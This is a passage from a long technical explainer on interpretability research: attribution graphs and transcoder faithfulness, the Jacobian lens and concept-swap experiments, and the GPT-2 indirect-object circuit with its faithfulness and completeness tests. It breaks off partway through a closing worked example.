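A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights into each node to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A + A² + A³ + … gives the total influence between each pair of nodes along paths of every length. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves around one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges.

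The threshold of 80% is a choice, and it changes how much of the computation survives. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes or pruned nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines a stricter measure, the replacement score, as the fraction of influence running from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. If a path has three steps and each step gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

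For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the cross-layer graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph has 0.37. This is a single example on the 18-layer model, but cross-layer transcoders also do better on average. The two graphs' completeness scores are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. If every step lost the same share of influence, the scores would correspond to paths of about two steps in the cross-layer graph and four in the per-layer graph. Most of the cross-layer graph's advantage therefore seems to come from its shorter paths.

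Even a pruned graph is hard to read, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes" and draw a diagram of those. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces this labour. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic. The scores above therefore don't apply to the diagrams that most readers see.

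### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph by Lindsey and colleagues contains both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" separately activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features have direct positive connections to the answer.

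*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses this example to argue that the graph directly explains the substitute model. It explains Haiku only if the substitute is faithful to Haiku's mechanism, which matching outputs alone can't establish.

After grouping the features, Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku then answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

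That swap is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer on this prompt, because it is hard to explain if Haiku only has a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The test is less informative about the hundreds of other nodes in the graph. Researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, because setting them to zero did too little. Some swaps to places other than US states needed even larger injections.

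Part of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The interventions fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so a direct effect on a feature before that layer has to match the graph. Effects further downstream are the real test, and Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effects on downstream features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, so the graphs rank effects by size fairly well. The comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a feature excites or inhibits another as predicted. The experiments also held attention patterns fixed, which removes one way the model could have differed from the graph's predictions.

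Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the 18-layer model, and compared how the activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse over later layers, and the size of the shifts became inaccurate much faster than their direction. They suspect that the frozen denominators cause this.

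Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they were better at reproducing the model's activations and next tokens. A researcher who chose a transcoder by reconstruction error or behavioural faithfulness could therefore pick a less mechanistically faithful one.

The usual scores can also rank replacement models differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model from the most active neurons in each MLP plus a small trained correction. It matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one widely used family of transcoders.

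### Steps that the transcoder skips

Being able to write to many layers can make a cross-layer transcoder unfaithful. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the write-up of a one-week research sprint, demonstrates this on a small network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes

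(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder was therefore behaviourally faithful on every input but misrepresented the mechanism, because the real network cannot compute the answer when its single second-layer neuron is removed.

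The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Adding a decoder vector to an already active feature increases the penalty less than activating a separate feature, because the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated. Two vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of √2, or about 1.4, while the lengths for two separate features would add up to 2.

The same thing is harder to show in a language model, where nobody knows the true mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B that used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily with depth.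 This fits the theory, although some of the concentration could reflect real redundancy across layers, which cross-layer transcoders are meant to remove.

One reader of the write-up argued that an unfaithful circuit is only a problem if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers replied that two different mechanisms could give the same outputs even on those inputs, so faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct prediction. The stronger requirement seems right for someone who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or looks up an answer, because the transcoder erased that difference.

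Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the risk. In their per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. They hoped that making the transcoder match each layer's output, and not only the final answer, would keep its mechanism close to the model's. In the toy network, the transcoder meets that condition and still gets the mechanism wrong. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread also constructs cases in which transcoders diverge from the mechanism they imitate.

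Skipping a step also shortens a path, and shorter paths tend to raise the replacement score. A higher score can therefore come from a better account of the model or from leaving out part of its computation.

### When attention does the work

Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved between two tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. For some prompts, the graph therefore misses the interesting part of the computation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model found the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Researchers call this kind of copying "induction", and earlier methods could already explain it in small models.

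Attribution graphs fail in the same way on multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model selected the correct option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. How much a head takes from each position depends on a score. In a standard head, the score is

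x_q · W · x_k,

where x_q is the residual stream at the position doing the looking, x_k is the stream at the position under consideration, and W is a fixed matrix. Writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for errors and biases. The largest pairs suggest why the head looked where it did. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a reader can tell which heads to inspect.

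For the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads respond to features marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the heads' input at "Sally" made Haiku stop copying the name and suggest common names for aunts. For the multiple-choice prompt, heads respond to "correct answer" features on the right option, and moving those features to another option changed Haiku's answer. But error nodes still hid much of how the model determines which answer is correct.

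For the extension, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer, because a transcoder graph can have an enormous number of routes through successive attention heads. The drawback is that the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, which may make the edges more specific to the prompt. Explaining an attention score also doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because positions compete and a head may attend to one mainly because the others scored low.

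*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse surrogates. This produced a clear graph of induction in a two-layer model, but that model was too limited to show much else.

### Insight on about a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to quantify, and it depends on what a researcher finds satisfying. They describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

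Some of the failures come from missing attention circuits, and others occur when the transcoder reconstructs a prompt badly. For example, Haiku refuses to write password-stealing software even when scrambled spelling and capital letters disguise the request. On the scrambled words, almost every node in the graph is an error node, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably saw few texts like this in training. Poor reconstruction of unusual prompts is a serious weakness for safety research, which often studies such prompts.

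The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing questions about Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to guess which of millions of inactive features could have mattered.

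A missing feature can also make it unclear whether the model performed a computation. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in "rabbit", and suppressing them changed the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

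Features that are too specific cause a different problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, only features that each promote "during" on some of them. Features also tended to become less general as the transcoder grew. A person can group the "during" features under one label, but two graphs with the same labels may then contain different features. This makes it difficult to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another.

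### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

In principle, researchers can read some of a transcoder's mechanisms from its weights, without choosing a prompt. This was the main motivation for *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an earlier paper that used per-layer transcoders. For the direct route along the residual stream, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between features s and t as

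V(s,t) = (Σ d_s^ℓ) · e_t,

which is the edge weight from before without attention. If V is 0.5 and s has activation 4, this route always contributes 2 to the input of t.

Most of these virtual weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, any two of three evenly spaced unit vectors in a plane have an inner product of −0.5, even if they represent unrelated things. Two features can therefore have a large weight between them without ever being active together. In a sample from the 18-layer model, many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

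One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation, giving more weight to tokens where the target feature is strongly active. Pairs of features that are never active together then get zero. After this correction, the strongest connections of a feature for naming games became much easier to understand. But some connections now rank as strong despite tiny virtual weights. The method also handles suppression badly, because a feature that suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. The corrected weights are average-case quantities that depend on the text used to compute the averages, whereas the original weights apply to every input to the replacement model.

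Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the inputs. They took the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of these prompts. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the connections between these features made sense.

The restriction helped because it removed many features unrelated to addition and let researchers run every prompt in the domain. They plotted each feature's activity for all pairs of numbers, which describes the feature completely on those prompts. The plots exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. Based on examples from ordinary text, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

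For 36 + 59, some of Haiku's features compute the last digit, 5, while others give a rough estimate of the sum, around 92, and together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as expected if the model added 9 to 9 in the last digit and kept the tens digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92.

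The lookup features, such as the one for 6 and 9, turn out to be necessary in this kind of surrogate. A feature's input before the threshold is a contribution from each number plus a constant, so

input(1,4) + input(2,3) = input(1,3) + input(2,4).

Suppose a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals together exceed twice the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. So no single step can detect "the sum is 5" in general, and Haiku's features need an intermediate one. This argument covers every pair of numbers, unlike the intervention on 36 + 59, but it applies only to features that read the two numbers separately and directly.

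### Combining graphs from several prompts

Few topics are as easy to enumerate as two-digit addition, so other researchers have pooled graphs from samples of prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed and varies the wording. It gives each feature one score per prompt, discards features whose changes have different signs on different prompts, and combines the remaining scores with a power mean,

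((s_1^ρ + … + s_m^ρ)/m)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to 1/2 favours features that recur, and setting it to 2 favours features with one very high score. With two prompts, a feature that scores 1 and 1 gets a combined score of 1 either way. A feature that scores 2 and 0 gets 0.5 when ρ is 1/2 and about 1.4 when ρ is 2, so the researcher's choice of ρ determines which feature ranks higher.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces graphs back from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations. Across 100 prompts for each concept, the graphs differed considerably at the periphery but shared a core of features. The features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is evidence of a common mechanism, but a feature can recur far more often than chance and still be absent from many graphs.

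## The Jacobian lens, one linear map averaged over a thousand prompts

Researchers pool attribution graphs by building a separate explanation for each prompt and then looking for what recurs. For the Jacobian lens, they instead average a model's slopes over a thousand prompts into one matrix per layer, then use the same matrices to read any later prompt. How well this works depends on how similar the slopes are across prompts.

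### An exact linear map for one input

A linear map can reproduce a language model's output almost perfectly if it only has to work for one input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, builds such maps by fixing the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that input. Like attribution graphs, this method freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream. Attribution graphs replace each MLP with a surrogate, while Golden keeps the MLP and freezes the nonlinear factor inside it.

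Some models, for example, use the function Swish(a) = a × sigmoid(a), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 2 the sigmoid is about 0.88, so the output is 1.76. If we freeze the sigmoid there, we get the line 0.88a, which matches the function's output at a = 2. But at a = −2 the line gives −1.76 and the function gives −0.24. The line also has the wrong slope even at a = 2, where the function's slope is about 1.09.

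With every such factor frozen, the model's output vector is a sum over the tokens of the prompt,

y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_k x_k,

where x_i is the starting representation of token i and J_i is a matrix. On models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the error was about a millionth of the spread of the output at 32-bit precision. But every matrix depends on the whole prompt, so changing one word means computing them all again. Golden notes that the match fails even in the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

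The tiny error is also limited evidence that a map explains the model, because for any non-zero input x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y, whatever the model does in between. Golden's maps are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, though each describes only one prompt. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest directions in the map correspond to "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and to "most", the model's prediction, on the output side.

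### Averaging the slopes

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) approximated how a model gets from a subject to an attribute by averaging Jacobians over a handful of examples of a single relation. Each relation needs its own map. The map for "plays the instrument", for instance, takes a representation of Miles Davis to "trumpet".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drop the restriction to one relation. Their Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text. For each layer ℓ, the matrix is

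J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at position t′. The derivative describes how a small change at t would shift the final stream at t′. The average E runs over every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data.

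To read an activation h_ℓ from any prompt, they compute

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the unembedding matrix that produces its logits, and the softmax turns those logits into probabilities. J_ℓ therefore stands in for all the layers after ℓ. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for each layer and position. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and treats the intermediate stream as if it were the final one.

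Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, and Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, a token's J-lens vector is the direction that raises the token's score most steeply on average across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how it is using the concept in that prompt. Suppose a representation of "spider" raises the score of "8" in a question about legs and of "silk" in a sentence about webs, and also makes the model more likely to say "spider" in most contexts. Averaging preserves the last effect and shrinks the other two.

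They tried several variants, with fairly similar results. One holds attention patterns fixed while computing the slopes, though this could make the vectors' causal effects larger. Another keeps only the effect on the current position, and a third keeps only the effect on later positions. Stopping one layer short of the end removed some noise, and they do this by default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they study most.

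### Two effects that an average conceals

If moving an activation in some direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average effect is 0. The lens then shows no effect for that direction, even though it changes the score in every context. The two slopes of the tent network cancel in the same way.

If a direction has an effect of 10 in one context in a hundred and 0 in the rest, its average effect is 0.1, the same as that of a direction with an effect of 0.1 everywhere. We can't distinguish the two using the lens alone, and in the rare context the lens underestimates the first direction's effect by a factor of a hundred.

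Gurnee and colleagues report that the individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. They therefore tried the median, which would be 0 in the second example, and considered leaving out outliers. The mean did slightly better at recovering the concepts they were looking for.

The average converges quickly. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens computed from ten prompts already beat the two rival lenses, and using 1,000 improved it modestly. So whatever the contexts share seems easy to estimate. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't recover effects that cancel out in the average. The lens is also used on some text that differs from its fitting text. Gurnee and colleagues fitted it on 128-token passages and used it to read transcripts of up to about 8,000 tokens.

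The lens gives a readout for any input, so in a sense it covers all inputs. But its accuracy is average-case, with no guaranteed bound on its error for a given prompt. A readout lists the words that the activation would tend to promote in typical contexts, which isn't really a prediction about the current prompt. Only an intervention can establish whether the model is using those concepts on that prompt.

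### Reading unspoken steps

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the readouts for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 contain 21, then 42, then the answer, 49. 21 reaches the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, and 42 about eight percentage points later. To check these depths, Gurnee and colleagues replaced each intermediate value with another at a single layer, using average activations from other prompts instead of J-lens vectors. The replacement changed the answer at about the same depths.

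They also compared the lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was absent from both the prompt and the predicted output. Like the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens uses one linear map per layer, but its map is trained to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens ranked the concepts highest in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and large for arithmetic and rhyme planning. The tuned lens came last because it tended to give the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. For a question whose intermediate step was Mars, it gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "Mars" first.

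The lenses ranked in the reverse order at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. As with transcoders, choosing by behavioural faithfulness would favour the option that reveals the least about the intermediate steps, here the tuned lens.

This comparison probably overstates how well the readouts work for someone who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers knew the right word and chose the position in advance, and they counted a concept as found if it ranked highly at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues also use the lens in safety audits, where nobody knows the right word beforehand.

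### Exchanging one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swap them. For a source token s and a target token t with J-lens vectors v_s and v_t, they find the two coordinates c that best describe the activation h in terms of those vectors. They then exchange the coordinates,

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V has v_s and v_t as its columns and σ swaps the two entries of c. If "spider" has coordinate 5 and "ant" has coordinate 1, the swap gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 5. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

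Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step factual questions, with targets chosen at random from the same category, such swaps produced the right new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens worked substantially less often.

J-lens vectors would be expected to affect what the model says, because Gurnee and colleagues chose them for their average effect on its output. The stronger evidence is that the model computes with the new concept, answering "6" because that is how many legs an ant has. Alternatively, the "spider" vector may already contain some of "8". If so, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier.

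Another control tests whether the concept's effect could come from a part of the activation outside the J-lens vectors. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They split this representation into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors, which typically held only 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

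| What they swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The J-lens part accounts for a small share of the variance but most of the causal effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the lens coordinates at later layers.

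Swaps were much less reliable when the researchers varied the operation as well as the concept. They took concepts from four categories and tested four operations on each, such as asking for a country's capital, language or continent. The swap gave the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. Failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the model handles small numbers by some other route or represents them in directions the lens doesn't capture.

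### Computation outside the lens

A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language with another. In the Spanish example, the model called the language French after the swap, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often across these tasks, so the readout alone would not have shown which tasks depended on it.

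Information can also affect the model's output without appearing in the lens readout. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke new lines at roughly the right column, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

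Removing J-lens vectors has similarly uneven effects. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Removing them across the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero and impaired translation and summarisation, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

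The lens also explains little of the variance in the activations. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were active above chance, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. This figure depends on limiting the number of vectors, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and without a limit J-lens vectors could reconstruct any activation. The swaps demonstrate that a small share of the variance doesn't imply a small causal role.

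An attribution graph built from J-lens vectors has the same gap. When the sum above was run again, this time on Sonnet 4.5, most of the influence on the output passed through nodes for what the vectors did not capture. The graph contained 21, 42, 49 and "doubled", and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping out the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The vectors seem to capture part of the doubling but not the first addition.

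### Noisy early layers and long words

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or whether the lens can't read them. The lens could plausibly fail here because an early activation passes through many more nonlinear steps before the output, so its effects have more chances to differ between contexts and cancel in the average.

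One experiment suggests that something in the model does change at about that depth. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' starting representations and measured, without using the lens, how close the activation was to each pure case. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other as the mixture crossed a threshold. This change coincides with the start of readable content, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing readable.

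*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a release of lenses for eight open models, pairs each Jacobian lens with an alternative that treats some nonlinear factors as constants when computing slopes, much as Golden does. The release claims cleaner readings in early layers for the alternative but gives no figures. If the claim holds up, some of the noise comes from the method.

The vocabulary also limits the J-lens, because each vector belongs to one token and many concepts take several. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one idea. Even when the words are complete, the readout is an unordered list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

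Gurnee and colleagues partly solve the problem of longer words with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they record the average activation just before the model would say the word, subtract the average for the other words, and correct for correlations between directions. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" didn't do. The Jacobian lens was much less successful for concepts with longer names, while the template lens's success stayed roughly constant. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer. It is also fitted to what the model is about to say and doesn't measure the effect of changing an activation.

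### Tests on open models

Anthropic released code for the method, so others can fit lenses to models with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the spider example on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" entered the Jacobian lens's list at layer 21 and topped it from layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, had fitted the Jacobian lens on 616 Wikipedia passages. The readout therefore also worked with a different model and different fitting text, although this was only one prompt and involved no swaps.

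Other researchers have started to use the lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe directions in a model's activations in words, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* finds that J-lens vectors in language and vision models roughly match after a rotation. Neither paper shows that a readout is right about a particular prompt. Repeating the swaps on open models would be a better check, because "Spanish" appeared in Sonnet's readouts even when swapping it changed nothing.

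## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2, averaged over a task

The Jacobian lens averages over ordinary text on any subject. Most circuit research averages over a much narrower range of text, prompts that all pose the same task. The best-known result of that research is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described this circuit, and several later papers tested it again in different ways.

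The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", its subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

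### Patching activations from another prompt

Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the heads responsible. In the basic method, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave an apple to". The experimenter then copies one component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures the change in the output. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 3.5 to 1, that component carried information the model needed about the names. The patch preserves anything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next.

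Patching a whole head changes the input to every later component that reads from it, whereas patching an edge changes the input to only one of them. Wang and colleagues used a variant called path patching, which isolates a head's effect on chosen later components along routes that pass through no other head. They started at the output, found the heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back towards the input.

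### Seven groups of heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
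| Induction heads | Send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass this signal on, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is strong. They attend to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each of the three name movers put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position, and that the position signal matters more.

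Surprisingly, removing all the name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. A researcher who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

The circuit explains little of what the MLPs do. The model still does the task well when any one MLP after the first layer is removed, but it fails when all of them are removed. So the MLPs contribute something that a diagram of attention heads omits, and the circuit covers less of the computation than its scores suggest.

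### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the circuit. The first was faithfulness, which they measured by replacing the activation of every head outside the circuit with its mean over corrupted prompts from the same template. This changed the average logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing backup. Suppose a model has two copies of the same mechanism and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one copy is perfectly faithful and still omits half of what the model uses. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads K from both the circuit C and the model M, and compares their average logit differences F:

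|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

This is small for every K when the circuit is complete. In the example, removing the copy in the circuit leaves the circuit empty, but the model still answers correctly.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The differences were small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for subsets with large differences by adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

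The third test, minimality, checks whether each head is needed. Wang and colleagues found that removing each head changed the logit difference if a suitable set of other heads was removed first, although for a few heads the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit that leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some others. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would choose the simpler circuit. Removing random subsets of heads or whole groups showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but a search for the worst subsets found about equally large failures in both.

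Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 would make errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the first mention of both names, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. So an average-case explanation correctly predicted a weakness on prompts outside the set used to find the explanation. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their original analysis doesn't cover.

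### A perfect average that is wrong everywhere

The 87% is a ratio of two averages. Consider two prompts on which a circuit does badly:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 300% |
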